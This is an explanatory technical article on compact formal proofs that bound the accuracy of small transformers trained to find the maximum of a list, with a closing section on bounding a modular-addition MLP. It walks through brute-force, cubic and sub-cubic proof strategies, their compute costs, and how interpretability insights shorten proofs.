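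They split the proof into a program $C$ and a mathematical argument $Q$. The program takes the model's weights and returns a number. The argument establishes that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever weights a model of this architecture has:

$$C(\mathcal M') \le \text{accuracy of } \mathcal M' \quad\text{for every model } \mathcal M'.$$

Running $C$ on a model $\mathcal M$ then gives a valid bound, $b = C(\mathcal M)$. Because $Q$ covers all possible weights, Gross and colleagues could use the same argument for all 151 models they trained from different random seeds. For the same reason, a wrong explanation can't produce a false bound. If $C$ relies on a pattern that a model lacks, it returns a low number for that model, possibly zero.

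The proof for one model consists of $Q$ and a trace, which is a record of every step $C$ took on that model's weights. $Q$ is a few pages long and stays the same for larger models, but the trace covers all the weights, about 8,300 of them in a max-of-4 model. Gross and colleagues therefore approximate the length of the proof by the amount of computation needed to run $C$. They estimate this in floating-point operations (additions, multiplications and so on) and also work out how it grows with the sizes of the vocabulary and the list. This measure assumes a proof system in which checking time is proportional to length. It leaves out the work of studying the model and devising $C$.

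A program that always returns 0 is a valid $C$, with a very short proof but a useless bound. The opposite extreme is a program that tries every input.

### Checking every list

The brute-force program runs the model on every list and returns the share it gets right. $Q$ is trivial here because this share is the accuracy by definition. Gross and colleagues estimate that checking all 16,777,216 lists takes about $2^{47}$ operations, or 140 trillion. Accuracy averages 0.9992 over the 151 models, so a model fails on roughly 13,000 lists on average.

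The estimate for brute force works out to about eight million operations per list, which looks high because a model with 8,300 weights should need only about 70,000 to process four tokens (one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token). With 70,000 operations per list, brute force would take about $2^{40}$ operations in total. Either way, each additional number in the list multiplies the number of inputs by 64, so brute force soon becomes infeasible.

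### Splitting the comparison between two answers

The shorter proof compares the maximum with one wrong answer at a time. Let $m$ be the maximum, $q$ the query token in the last place, and $r$ a wrong answer. The difference between the logits of $r$ and $m$ is a sum of three parts:

$$\ell_r - \ell_m = \underbrace{u_q}_{\text{direct path}} + \underbrace{\sum_i a_i w_i}_{\text{positions}} + \underbrace{\sum_i a_i v_{t_i}}_{\text{tokens}}.$$

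Here $a_i$ is the attention weight on position $i$, and $t_i$ is the token there. Full attention to token $t$ would favour $r$ over $m$ by $v_t = \text{EVOU}_{t,r} - \text{EVOU}_{t,m}$, the difference between two entries in one row of the OV matrix. The $w_i$ are the corresponding differences for positions, from the matrix PVOU, and $u_q$ comes from the direct path. The model is right on a list if this sum is negative for every $r$.

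The direct path is easy, since $u_q$ is a known number once we fix $q$, $m$ and $r$. For the positions, Gross and colleagues pessimise, which means that they replace a part of the computation they don't track exactly by the value that most harms the model. The attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so

$$\sum_i a_i w_i \le \max_i w_i.$$

The program can now ignore how attention divides among the positions and use the largest $w_i$ every time. This loses little because the position effects are small in these models.

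Interpretability researchers often test an explanation in a similar way, by removing the parts of the model that should matter little if the explanation is correct. For example, Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero, and average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. That experiment tests only one replacement value, whereas pessimising covers every value the part can take, so its conclusion holds without further experiments.

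The same shortcut fails for the tokens. If the program allowed any division of attention, the worst case would put all of it on a wrong number and none on the maximum, and the bound would be zero. The real model can't do this, because the tokens in the list determine the attention weights. The proof therefore has to consider each token's effect on the logits together with the attention that token receives.

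### From mixed lists to pure sequences

Pure sequences make this possible. A pure sequence contains at most three distinct tokens: the maximum, the query token and one other. Take the list [5, 40, 12, 30], with maximum 40 and query token 30. Its other two tokens, 5 and 12, differ from each other, so it isn't pure. Filling both of their places with the same token gives two pure sequences:

- [5, 40, 5, 30]
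- [12, 40, 12, 30]

If the model is right on both by the program's calculation, it must also be right on the original list. To see why, write $g_t$ for the exponential of the score that the query gives to token $t$, and leave out the small effect of position on the scores for now. For a list with the tokens $m$, $q$, $x$ and $y$, the token part of the logit difference is

$$A(x,y) = \frac{g_mv_m + g_qv_q + g_xv_x + g_yv_y}{g_m + g_q + g_x + g_y}.$$

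For the pure sequence with two copies of $x$, it is

$$A(x,x) = \frac{g_mv_m + g_qv_q + 2g_xv_x}{g_m + g_q + 2g_x} = \frac{N_x}{D_x},$$

and $A(y,y) = N_y/D_y$ in the same way. Adding the two numerators gives exactly twice the numerator of $A(x,y)$, and adding the two denominators gives twice its denominator. So

$$A(x,y) = \frac{N_x + N_y}{D_x + D_y} = \frac{D_x\,A(x,x) + D_y\,A(y,y)}{D_x + D_y}.$$

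The mixed list's value is a weighted average of the two pure values, with positive weights, so it can't exceed the larger one. The direct path depends only on $q$, $m$ and $r$, and the pessimised position part only on $m$ and $r$, so both are the same for all three lists. So if the total is negative for both pure lists, it is negative for the mixed list too.

In the example, a wrong answer such as 12 gets the most help when both free places hold the same token, whichever of the two helps it more. This is true whatever the trained weights are, even if 5 draws more attention than 12. Gross and colleagues prove the general case, with any number of free places, by replacing one token at a time and comparing signs. They call the property convexity because, as in convex optimisation, one can find the worst case by checking only the extremes.

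(The main text of the paper defines a larger set of "adjacent" pure sequences, which lets the query token and the maximum fill the free places too. For [5, 40, 12, 30] that set has 31 members, but the proof in the appendix needs only the two types above.)

### Pessimising over the order

The scores also depend slightly on a token's position. The exponential of a score is then $g_tp_i$, where $p_i$ is a factor for position $i$. The averaging argument still works as long as the position of the maximum is fixed, but the order of the tokens now matters. For example, two 5s and a 40 can come before the 30 in three different orders.

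The program doesn't need all three. Let $p$ be the factor of the place that holds the 40, and let $F$ be the sum of the factors of the three places before the query. The two 5s then share the remaining $F-p$, and the token part becomes

$$\frac{\text{constant} + p\,g_{40}v_{40} + (F-p)\,g_5v_5}{\text{constant} + p\,g_{40} + (F-p)\,g_5}.$$

This is one linear function of $p$ divided by another, and the denominator stays positive. Such a ratio never switches between rising and falling as $p$ grows, so its largest value is at one end of the range. Testing the 40 in the places that draw the least and the most attention is therefore enough.

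For [5, 40, 12, 30], this leaves two pure types with two orders each. If all four pass against every wrong answer, the proof covers all six orders of 5, 40 and 12 before the final 30.

### Counting without running the model

The same checks serve many lists. The one for two 12s, for instance, also applies when the other token is 7 or 33 instead of 5. For each maximum, query token and number $c$ of smaller numbers before the query, the program finds the tokens that pass when they fill all $c$ places. If $n$ tokens pass, it adds

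$$\binom{3}{c}\,n^c$$

to the number of lists proved correct. The first factor counts the ways to choose the $c$ places, and the second counts the ways to fill them with tokens that passed. With maximum 40 and query 30, the numbers are as follows if every check passes.

| Smaller numbers before the query | Pure types to check | Lists covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 40 | 120 |
| 2 | 40 | 4,800 |
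| Total | 81 | 4,921 |

Over all maxima and query tokens, there are 178,816 pure types, about one for every 94 lists.

Each check also takes much less computation than running the model, because the program computes the five tables EU, EQKE, EQKP, EVOU and PVOU once and stores them. A check then only looks up entries, computes the softmax over four positions and adds up the results.

When $c$ is at least 1, the program also avoids comparing the maximum with each wrong answer separately, which would add another loop over the vocabulary. Instead, it stores the most harmful value over all wrong answers for each token and for the direct path, then combines these stored values. For a vocabulary of $N$ and lists of length $K$, the total computation is then proportional to $N^3K^2$, with one factor of $N$ each for the maximum, the query and the third token. Gross and colleagues therefore call this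 the cubic proof. Brute force requires computation proportional to $N^{K+1}Kd$, where $d$ is the hidden size.

### The bound

The cubic proof gives an accuracy bound of 0.9531 on average over the 151 models, with a standard deviation of 0.0087. It takes about $2^{25}$ operations, or 34 million. Brute force is estimated to take four million times as many, or about 30,000 times as many if the lower figure of $2^{40}$ is used.

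Gross and colleagues also applied the program to models for longer lists. Since they couldn't run those models on every input, they estimated the true accuracy by importance sampling, which draws some inputs more often than others and corrects for this in the average.

| List length | True accuracy | Cubic bound | Brute-force operations | Cubic operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9992 | 0.953 | $2^{47}$ | $2^{25}$ |
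| 5 | 0.9990 (estimated) | 0.941 | $2^{54}$ | $2^{26}$ |
| 10 | 0.9988 (estimated) | 0.914 | $2^{86}$ | $2^{28}$ |
| 20 | 0.995 (estimated) | 0.884 | $2^{148}$ | $2^{29}$ |

For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{70}$ times as much compute as training GPT-3, while the cubic proof takes less than two minutes. The proven bound on accuracy gets weaker as the lists grow, although the models remain almost as accurate.

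### Where the lost 4.6 points come from

In max-of-4, the bound is 4.6 percentage points below the true accuracy, so each model gets about 770,000 lists right that the proof doesn't cover. Gross and colleagues don't break this gap down by cause, but several steps in the program can cause it.

The most likely cause of failed checks is the shortcut that combines the worst wrong answers. Suppose the list contains one 40 and two 39s, and the other numbers have no effect. With a score slope of 1.236, the 40 gets about 63% of the attention and the 39s share the other 37%. The next table uses invented values for how much each answer gains relative to 40.

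| Attention | Wrong answer 39 | Wrong answer 41 |
|---|---|---|
| All on 40 | −20 | −7 |
| All on 39 | +18 | −3 |
| 63% on 40, 37% on 39 | −5.9 | −5.5 |

Both totals are negative, so the model outputs 40. But the program takes the larger value from each of the first two rows, −7 and +18, and combines them into a total of about +2. The check therefore fails, even though no single wrong answer could have a total that high.

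If 39 fails when it fills both free places, the program's counting step then discards every list that has 39 in either place. This includes [39, 40, 5, 30], where 39 occurs only once and gets less than a third of the attention that 40 does.

A rough calculation suggests that these two steps could explain nearly all of the loss. It assumes that a check fails only when the maximum occurs once and the number one below it fills all the other places before the query. The program would then discard every list with a single maximum and at least one copy of that lower number before the last place. There are 756,063 such lists, or 4.5% of all inputs, so the bound would be about 95.5%, close to the measured 95.3%. In 98% of these lists, the lower number occurs only once before the last place. Nobody seems to have tested the assumption, however, and the failing checks must differ somewhat between models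 because their bounds do.

Assuming the worst case over positions probably lowers the proven accuracy less. The program applies the worst position effect on the logits to every list, and if one order of the tokens fails, it doesn't count any of the other orders as correct. It can also combine an order that is bad for the attention scores with a position that is bad for the logits, even when the two don't occur together.

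### What the proof uses and what it leaves open

The proof uses little of the account of the mechanism. The argument $Q$ relies on the architecture, which allows the split into three parts, and on the softmax producing a weighted average. Gross and colleagues had found from studying the trained models that the position-dependent tables matter little, so they could assume the worst case there without lowering the bound much. The program looks up the scores and OV entries it needs, so the proof doesn't have to assume that larger numbers get higher scores or that the head copies. The bound is high because the tables contain these patterns. Shorter proofs have to use the patterns directly.

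The proof bounds the model's average accuracy over a finite set of lists. It doesn't guarantee that the model is right on any list the program failed to count, and covering other list lengths or vocabularies would require running the program again on a suitable model. Because the program bounds the accuracy separately for each group of lists, reweighting the groups gives a bound for other distributions over the same lists. This bound could be weak if the new distribution favours lists whose two largest numbers are close together, which probably account for most of the accuracy the proof fails to establish.

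In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, write that they don't expect provable guarantees for large neural networks to work in the long run. They still see this project as a useful step towards alternatives.

There is also a gap in the max-of-4 proof itself. The argument $Q$ is about real numbers, while the computer runs both the model and $C$ with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which it rounds after each operation. To close the gap, one would have to bound two errors. One, $\varepsilon$, is the difference between the computed value of $C$ and its exact value. The other, $\varepsilon'$, is the difference between the accuracy of the model in exact arithmetic and the accuracy of the rounded model that people actually run. The bound for the rounded model would then be

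$$b - \varepsilon - \varepsilon'.$$

Rounding can change the count only where a logit difference is extremely close to zero, so both errors are probably tiny. Gross and colleagues expect existing verification methods to handle them but leave this to future work. Until then, 0.9531 is a computed value rather than a fully proved bound on the model as it runs. Brute force mostly avoids the problem because it runs the rounded model itself.

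## How short can the proof become, and what accuracy does it still guarantee?

The cubic proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average and takes about 34 million operations. It runs a separate check for every combination of maximum, query token and third token. A shorter proof can't check all these triples, or compare every pair of maximum and query token with all 64 possible answers. Gross and colleagues found proofs that do neither and take about two million operations, a sixteenth as many. The best of these "sub-cubic" proofs guarantees 70.2% accuracy on average.

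### One check for all the small numbers

In the models trained to find a maximum, attention scores rise with the key token for every query. A number far below the maximum therefore gets almost no attention, and its row of the OV matrix has little effect on the output. For this reason, the sub-cubic proofs choose a gap $g$ and handle all the numbers from 0 to $m-g$ together, where $m$ is the maximum.

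Take maximum 40, query token 30 and a gap of 3, so that the numbers from 0 to 37 form one group. The program finds the highest score that the query gives to any number in the group. From this it works out $A$, the smallest share of attention that the copies of 40 can receive. It also finds $V$, the largest difference between two entries in the same OV row, over all the rows in the group. The check is then

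$$\hat u_q + \hat w_m + A\,\hat v_m + (1-A)\,V < 0.$$

Here $\hat v_m$ is the largest logit of any wrong answer minus the logit of 40 when all attention is on 40. This difference is negative if the head copies. The terms $\hat u_q$ and $\hat w_m$ are upper limits on what the direct path and the positions can add for a wrong answer.

The share $A$ depends on how many smaller numbers the list contains, so the program runs this check for zero, one and two of them before the query. These three checks replace the 81 that the cubic proof needs for the same maximum and query. Over all maxima and query tokens, the total falls from 178,816 checks to 6,301. With two smaller numbers, passing the check proves that the model is correct on $3\times 38^2 = 4{,}332$ of the 4,800 possible lists. The algorithm as printed counts 37 numbers in the group instead of 38, so its bound is valid but slightly lower.

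The program goes through each row of the QK matrix once and records the highest score so far, so it doesn't have to assume that the scores increase. If they do, the highest score in the group belongs to 37 and is well below the score of 40. If some small number had an unusually high score, $A$ would be small and the check would probably fail.

The check covers many lists at once, but it assumes a worst case that may not occur in any real list. The number in the group that gets the most attention is usually 37, while the row with the largest spread might belong to 5. The program would then combine the attention on 37 with the harm from 5. It also uses the spread of a whole row, although only differences from the logit of 40 matter. The spread doesn't depend on the maximum, so the program can compute it once per number and reuse it.

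### What a close runner-up costs

Gross and colleagues found that, in one of their models, full attention to the maximum typically puts its logit at least 7 points above all others. The typical spread of an OV row is about 43 points, so in the worst case, full attention to a smaller number favours a wrong answer by that much. The score slope in this model is about 1.22, so each step down from the maximum divides the attention by 3.4. The table shows the possible harm from smaller numbers, on a scale where the maximum contributes 7 points toward the right answer.

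| Distance below the maximum | Attention relative to the maximum | Harm from one such number | Harm from three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 12.7 | 38 |
| 2 | 0.087 | 3.7 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

With one smaller number, a distance of two keeps the harm below 7. With three smaller numbers, the distance must be at least three. The direct path and the positions also use up part of the margin, and some rows have a spread larger than 43.

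If the list contains a number inside the gap, such as 38 or 39 in the example, the program counts the list as wrong. We can work out how many lists this removes when the gap is the same everywhere. The remaining lists contain only copies of the maximum and numbers at least $g$ below it. Lowering every copy of the maximum by $g-1$ turns them into ordinary lists of the numbers from 0 to $64-g$, so their share of all lists is very nearly

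$$\left(\frac{65-g}{64}\right)^4.$$

This is 94% for a gap of 2, 88% for a gap of 3 and 77% for a gap of 5. Gross and colleagues report that typical gaps in the model they examined are between 1 and 5, and that relying on them leaves out about 6.9% of the lists. But a bound of 70.2% corresponds to a gap of more than 6. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the crude check, which needs larger gaps than the model's behaviour requires.

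The proof's length doesn't include the search for suitable gaps, because the proof only has to store the gaps and verify that the checks pass. The simplest search takes longer than brute force, but Gross and colleagues expect that it would be easy to speed up. They also sketch a way to recover some lists with a close runner-up, using extra tables for the numbers inside the gap, but they did not implement it.

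### Mean+diff

The direct path's contribution depends on the query token and a wrong answer, while the OV contribution depends on that wrong answer and the maximum, so adding the two for every combination takes $64^3 = 262{,}144$ sums. Taking the worst value of each contribution separately takes much less computation, but like the shortcut in the cubic proof, it can mix the effects of two different wrong answers.

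The "mean+diff" trick reduces this error. Suppose we want a lower limit on $f(x,y)+h(y,z)$ but can vary only two of the three variables at a time. The table gives invented values.

| | $y=1$ | $y=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f(1,y)$ | 11 | 2 |
| $f(2,y)$ | 9 | −2 |
| Average of $f$ over $x$ | 10 | 0 |
| $h(y,1)$ | −8 | 3 |
| $h(y,2)$ | −10 | 1 |

The true minimum of the sum is −1, from $9-10$ or $-2+1$. Minimising $f$ and $h$ separately gives $-2-10=-12$, because $f$ is smallest at $y=2$ and $h$ is smallest at $y=1$.

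Mean+diff first splits $f$ into its average $\bar f(y)$ and a remainder:

$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f+h] \;\ge\; \min_{y,z}\,[\bar f(y)+h(y,z)] \;+\; \min_{x,y}\,[f(x,y)-\bar f(y)].$$

The first minimum is $10-10=0$ and the second is −2, so the lower limit is −2 instead of −12. The inequality always holds, because the minimum of a sum is never less than the sum of the separate minima. It gives a good limit when $f$ varies much more with $y$ than with $x$. Otherwise, the limit can be worse than the simple one. Replacing the minima with maxima gives upper limits.

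In the proof, $x$ is the query token, $y$ the wrong answer and $z$ the maximum. The direct path mostly favours larger numbers by similar amounts for every query, so its average over queries captures most of its effect. The program also averages the maximum's share of attention over queries, which works because the scores hardly depend on the query. Without mean+diff, the sub-cubic proof's accuracy bound falls from 0.702 to 0.349.

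### Replacing the QK matrix by its largest part

The sub-cubic proof still computes the full QK matrix by multiplying $E_q$, $Q$, $K^T$ and $\bar E^T$. The last multiplication takes on the order of $N^2d$ operations, where $N$ is the vocabulary size and $d$ the hidden size. The proof can be shortened further because the QK matrix is nearly rank one.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) expresses a matrix as a sum of products $u(q)\,v(k)$, each multiplied by a singular value that gives its size. For the QK matrix before scaling, the largest singular value averages 7,800 over the 151 models, and the second largest averages 13. In the product with the largest singular value, $u(q)$ is about $1/8$ for every query, and $v(k)$ increases with the key.

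The program can find the largest product from the four factors with work proportional to $Nd^2$, without computing the full matrix. It then uses the exact score differences from that product and subtracts an allowance $R$ for the remainder:

$$\text{lead of } m \text{ over } t \;\ge\; \text{lead in the rank-one part} \;-\; R.$$

For this to be valid, $R$ must be at least as large as the difference between any two entries in the same row of the remainder. Multiplying the remainder by a vector with a 1 in one place, a −1 in another and zeros elsewhere subtracts one entry from another in each row. This vector has length $\sqrt2$, and the remainder can stretch a vector by at most a factor of $\sigma_1$, its largest singular value, which the SVD provides. So $R = \sqrt2\,\sigma_1$ is large enough.

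### Max row-diff

The "max row-diff" trick limits the spread of a row, meaning its largest entry minus its smallest, without the full product. For a row vector $a$ and a matrix $B$ with rows $B_k$,

$$\text{spread}(aB) \le \sum_k |a_k|\;\text{spread}(B_k).$$

For example, let

$$a = (2,\,-1), \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 & 2\\ 5 & 4 & 4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of $B$ have spreads of 2 and 1, so the limit is $2\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 1 = 5$. The actual product, $(1,-2,0)$, has a spread of 3. If we used only the sizes of the entries, each entry of the product could be as large as $2\cdot3+1\cdot5=11$ in either direction, which allows a spread of 22. Max row-diff gives a tighter limit because adding a constant to a whole row of $B$ doesn't change any spread, just as adding a constant to a row of scores doesn't change the softmax.

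The trick saves work because the program computes each row's spread once and reuses it for every $a$. Multiplying a $64\times32$ matrix by a $32\times64$ matrix takes 131,072 multiplications, while finding the 32 spreads and adding them up for each of the 64 rows takes about 4,000 steps.

Gross and colleagues shrink the remainder before bounding it by removing two rank-one parts from each of the embedding matrices $E_q$ and $\bar E$, and one from each of $Q$ and $K$. Multiplying out the four factors then gives $3\cdot3\cdot2\cdot2 = 36$ terms. In 35 of them, at least one factor has rank one, so the term has rank one and takes little compute. Only the product of the four leftover matrices needs an error bound.

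The table below gives the limits for the one model they examined in detail. In this model, one step in the size of the key changes the unscaled score by about 7. The last column uses this rate to express each limit as the extra gap it would require.

| Method | Limit on the spread | Extra gap |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out and measure | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Max row-diff on two partial products | 7.94 | 1.2 |
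| The same, with two parts removed from every factor | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| $\sqrt2\,\sigma_1$ of the whole leftover product | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| $\sqrt2$ times the product of the four factors' $\sigma_1$ | about 43 | 6 |
| Max row-diff applied repeatedly | 97 | 14 |
| Frobenius norms of the four factors | 2,732 | about 400 |

The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is very quick to compute but useless here. Applying max row-diff repeatedly also takes little compute, because it never multiplies two of the large matrices together. But each step replaces the entries with their absolute values, so positive and negative contributions can no longer cancel, and the limit grows to about fifty times the true spread.

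The leftover matrices look almost like random noise, but some pattern remains. When Gross and colleagues replaced the matrices' entries with random values from the same distribution, the largest spread fell from 1.85 to about 1.31. The errors from the real matrices are larger for large queries and keys. Gross and colleagues suggest that these larger errors persist after training because a large maximum tends to be further from the second-largest number.

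### The bounds and their costs

The same methods apply to the direct path, which is a product of only two matrices. The table below gives the main results for lists of four. The last column gives the approximate gap that would produce the same bound, calculated with the formula for a constant gap.

| Proof | Accuracy bound | Operations | Equivalent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 0.953 | $2^{25}$ | – |
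| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | $2^{21}$ | 6 |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 0.349 | $2^{21}$ | 16 |
| Low-rank QK | 0.675 | $2^{22}$ | 7 |
| Low-rank QK, SVD only | 0.284 | $2^{22}$ | 18 |
| Low-rank direct path | 0.633 | $2^{21}$ | 8 |
| Low-rank QK and direct path | 0.610 | $2^{21}$ | 8 |
| Quadratic QK | 0.316 | $2^{21}$ | 17 |
| Quadratic QK and direct path | 0.283 | $2^{21}$ | 18 |

Replacing the QK matrix by its largest part lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than three percentage points if the program bounds the remainder well. The SVD-only version uses $\sqrt2\,\sigma_1$ and apparently leaves out mean+diff too, which would explain much of why its accuracy bound is lower. The quadratic QK proofs apply max row-diff repeatedly, so the computation for the QK matrix grows only with $Nd$. They need a gap about ten numbers larger than the low-rank QK proof does, roughly what we would expect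 from the previous table.

A version that uses only SVD for the direct path does far worse, guaranteeing an accuracy of only 0.0000034, or about 57 of the 16.8 million lists. These are probably the lists made of four copies of one number, for which the program can compute the direct path exactly. There are 64 such lists, but the OV matrix doesn't raise the attended number's own logit the most for numbers up to about 6, which leaves 57.

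None of the low-rank or quadratic proofs is clearly shorter than the plain sub-cubic one in these small models. The vocabulary is only twice the hidden size, so replacing work proportional to $N^2d$ with work proportional to $Nd^2$ only halves it, and verifying the SVD adds more operations. The savings would grow with the vocabulary, but only up to a point, because every proof in the table still multiplies out the OV matrix, which takes work proportional to $N^2d$.

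Gross and colleagues count 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. The 100 variants combine ten ways of bounding the error in the QK matrix, five ways of handling the direct path, and the choice of whether to use mean+diff when adding up the contributions. Two of the five direct-path methods multiply the path out, and three use max row-diff. One of the five, which the paper includes only for comparison, can never give the best bound. Every variant gives a valid bound for every model, so one can run them all on a model and keep the highest bound.

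### Longer lists and a larger vocabulary

Gross and colleagues ran the same programs on another 604 models, trained on lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers and on lists of 10 with a vocabulary of 128.

| List length | Vocabulary | Cubic | Sub-cubic | Without mean+diff | Quadratic QK | Sub-cubic operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.953 | 0.702 | 0.349 | 0.316 | $2^{21}$ |
| 5 | 64 | 0.941 | 0.705 | 0.405 | 0.354 | $2^{22}$ |
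| 10 | 64 | 0.914 | 0.674 | 0.539 | 0.392 | $2^{23}$ |
| 10 | 128 | 0.882 | 0.622 | 0.390 | 0.350 | $2^{24}$ |
| 20 | 64 | 0.884 | 0.561 | 0.486 | 0.322 | $2^{24}$ |

The sub-cubic proof takes a sixteenth as many operations as the cubic one for lists of four and about a thirtieth as many for lists of 20. For lists of 20, though, it guarantees an accuracy of only 56.1%.

That is still much better than we would expect if the gap stayed constant. Longer lists are more likely to contain a number just below the maximum. A gap of 6 covers 72% of the lists of four but only 20% of the lists of 20. To cover 56% of the lists of 20, the gap has to be about 3. Models trained on longer lists may learn steeper scores, because close runners-up occur more often in their training data. The maximum of 20 random numbers is also nearly always close to 63, so the bound depends mainly on how well the model separates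 the largest numbers.

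## What limits these proofs, and have they reached other models?

The shorter proofs use more facts about the trained models, such as the nearly rank-one QK matrix, but they guarantee less accuracy. Gross and colleagues still conclude that short proofs require and provide understanding of a model. To test this, they had to measure how much understanding a proof uses.

### Counting what a proof leaves unexplained

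Their measure, unexplained dimensionality, is the number of values still needed to describe the model's behaviour completely if everything the proof assumes about the model's structure is true. For example, if a proof treats part of the model as an unknown function that gives two real numbers for each of 64 tokens, that part adds 2 × 64 = 128 to the proof's total.

Brute force treats the whole model as one unknown function. The model outputs 64 logits for each of the $64^4$ possible lists, for a total of $64^5 = 2^{30}$, or about a billion logits. The cubic proof assumes that the logits come from five tables. Three have 64 × 64 entries each and the two position tables have 64 × 4 each, for a total of 12,800 entries.

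| Proof | Unexplained dimensions | Operations | Accuracy bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{30}$ | $2^{47}$ | 0.999 |
| Cubic | $2^{14}$ | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{13}$ | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 |
| Low-rank QK | $2^{12}$ | $2^{22}$ | 0.675 |
| Quadratic QK | $2^{12}$ | $2^{21}$ | 0.316 |

Proofs that leave less unexplained tend to be shorter, a correlation Gross and colleagues call suggestive. It comes almost entirely from the large differences between brute force, the cubic proof and the sub-cubic proofs. Among the sub-cubic proofs, length and the amount left unexplained each vary by about a factor of two and aren't correlated. The overall correlation is also partly built in, because a program must perform at least one operation on every value it looks up.

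The measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained is rough. It counts more unexplained values for the cubic proof than the model has weights (about 8,300), because it ignores the fact that the tables are products of smaller matrices. Extending the low-rank approximation from the QK matrix to the direct path also raises the count from $2^{12}$ back to $2^{13}$, even though the resulting proof uses more structure.

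Gross and colleagues give an example of a proof that provides understanding. They replace every row of the direct path's table with the average row, and the bound barely changes, so the direct path must be nearly the same for every query token. But a plot of the table already shows this, and they acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight.

The OV matrix is their example of the opposite case, in which missing understanding makes a proof longer. Every sub-cubic proof still multiplies this matrix out in full. A low-rank approximation works for the QK matrix because one pattern dominates it, but a matrix that copies needs a large diagonal entry in every row. A 64-by-64 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has 64 equal singular values, so keeping only one would lose nearly all the copying. The trained head copies most of the 64 numbers through only 32 dimensions,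 and nobody has found an explanation of this that would shorten the proof.

### Closer approximations and weaker bounds

Some models fit the rank-one description of the QK matrix better than others. Gross and colleagues measure the fit by the ratio of the largest singular value to the second largest, which averages about 620. For the proofs that bound the remainder with a plain SVD, they fitted a line across the 151 models:

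$$\frac{\text{accuracy bound}}{\text{true accuracy}} \approx 0.44 + 0.00020 \times \text{ratio}.$$

The line accounts for 41% of the variation between models ($R^2 = 0.41$). A model whose ratio is one standard deviation (130) above average has a bound about 2.6 percentage points higher. For the other list lengths and vocabulary sizes, $R^2$ is between 0.22 and 0.42.

Gross and colleagues take this as evidence that a more faithful explanation gives a better bound, even for proofs of the same length. However, the plain SVD proofs subtract an amount proportional to the largest singular value of the remainder after the rank-one part is taken out, so a larger remainder gives a worse bound by construction. The trend is less clear for proofs that bound the remainder in other ways.

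Pooling all the strategies reverses the relationship, so that proofs using more understanding have weaker bounds. Gross and colleagues describe this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses once the groups are combined. In their explanation, understanding lets a proof compress the model, which loses information unless the model fits the description exactly. It therefore makes sense to compare proofs of similar length. The mean+diff trick, for example, doubles the sub-cubic bound at about the same proof length.

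They also argue that weak bounds reveal gaps in our understanding of a model, and they expect the bounds to get stronger as the field develops better tools. This is plausible, but it makes the original claim hard to refute, since a strong short proof would count as a sign of understanding and a weak one as a sign that some is missing. A fairer test is whether bounds can separate good explanations from bad ones when there is other evidence about which are good. Later work on a different task came closer to such a test.

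### Why small errors compound

Gross and colleagues consider compounding error the main obstacle to short proofs. Once a proof has removed the low-rank parts of the four matrices behind the QK matrix, the remaining noise has little effect on the scores, but it is hard to prove this without multiplying the matrices out.

In the most closely examined model, the four leftover matrices can stretch a vector by factors of at most about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. A proof that uses only these factors has to allow for a total stretch of about 30. The actual product stretches no vector by more than 7.6, because the direction one matrix stretches most isn't the one the next matrix stretches most.

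Cancellation between positive and negative terms widens the gap between the worst case a proof must allow for and the typical value. Each entry in a product of two such matrices is a sum of 32 terms. If every term has size 1 and a random sign, the sum is typically about $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$, but a proof that ignores the signs must allow for 32. After three multiplications, the worst case is about 180 times the typical value.

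The crudest bound on the leftover product, which uses the Frobenius norms, is about 1,500 times too large, so the guarantee becomes trivial. Multiplying out the matrices reveals the cancellations, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that work.

A deeper network has more matrices in sequence, so the worst-case estimate gets further from the network's actual behaviour with each layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why noise fails to build up across layers. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour.

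### Modular addition with an MLP

The models that find a maximum have no MLP layers. Linear layers can be multiplied together into a single matrix, but the nonlinear step inside an MLP prevents this. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to bound what an MLP does, using one-layer transformers that compute $(a+b) \bmod 59$. The attention weights are fixed, so the 512-neuron MLP has to do the nonlinear part of the computation.

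Each neuron applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons fall into a few groups, each with its own frequency $k$ (a multiple of $2\pi/59$). Within a group, neuron $i$ has a phase $\phi_i$. It responds to $a+b$ and raises or lowers the logit of each possible answer $c$. Apart from a factor that depends on $a-b$, adding up the neurons approximates the integral

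$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The right side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. Each neuron acts as one rectangle in an approximation of the area under the curve.

This picture gives a short proof. Yip and colleagues split ReLU into a linear half, which is easy to handle, and an absolute-value half. The curve for the absolute-value half is never steeper than 2, so a rectangle of width $w$ centred on its neuron's phase misses the true area by at most $w^2/2$. The program adds up these error bounds for all the neurons, with a correction for off-centre rectangles. The slope bound is the same for all $a$, $b$ and $c$, so one pass over the neurons covers every input.

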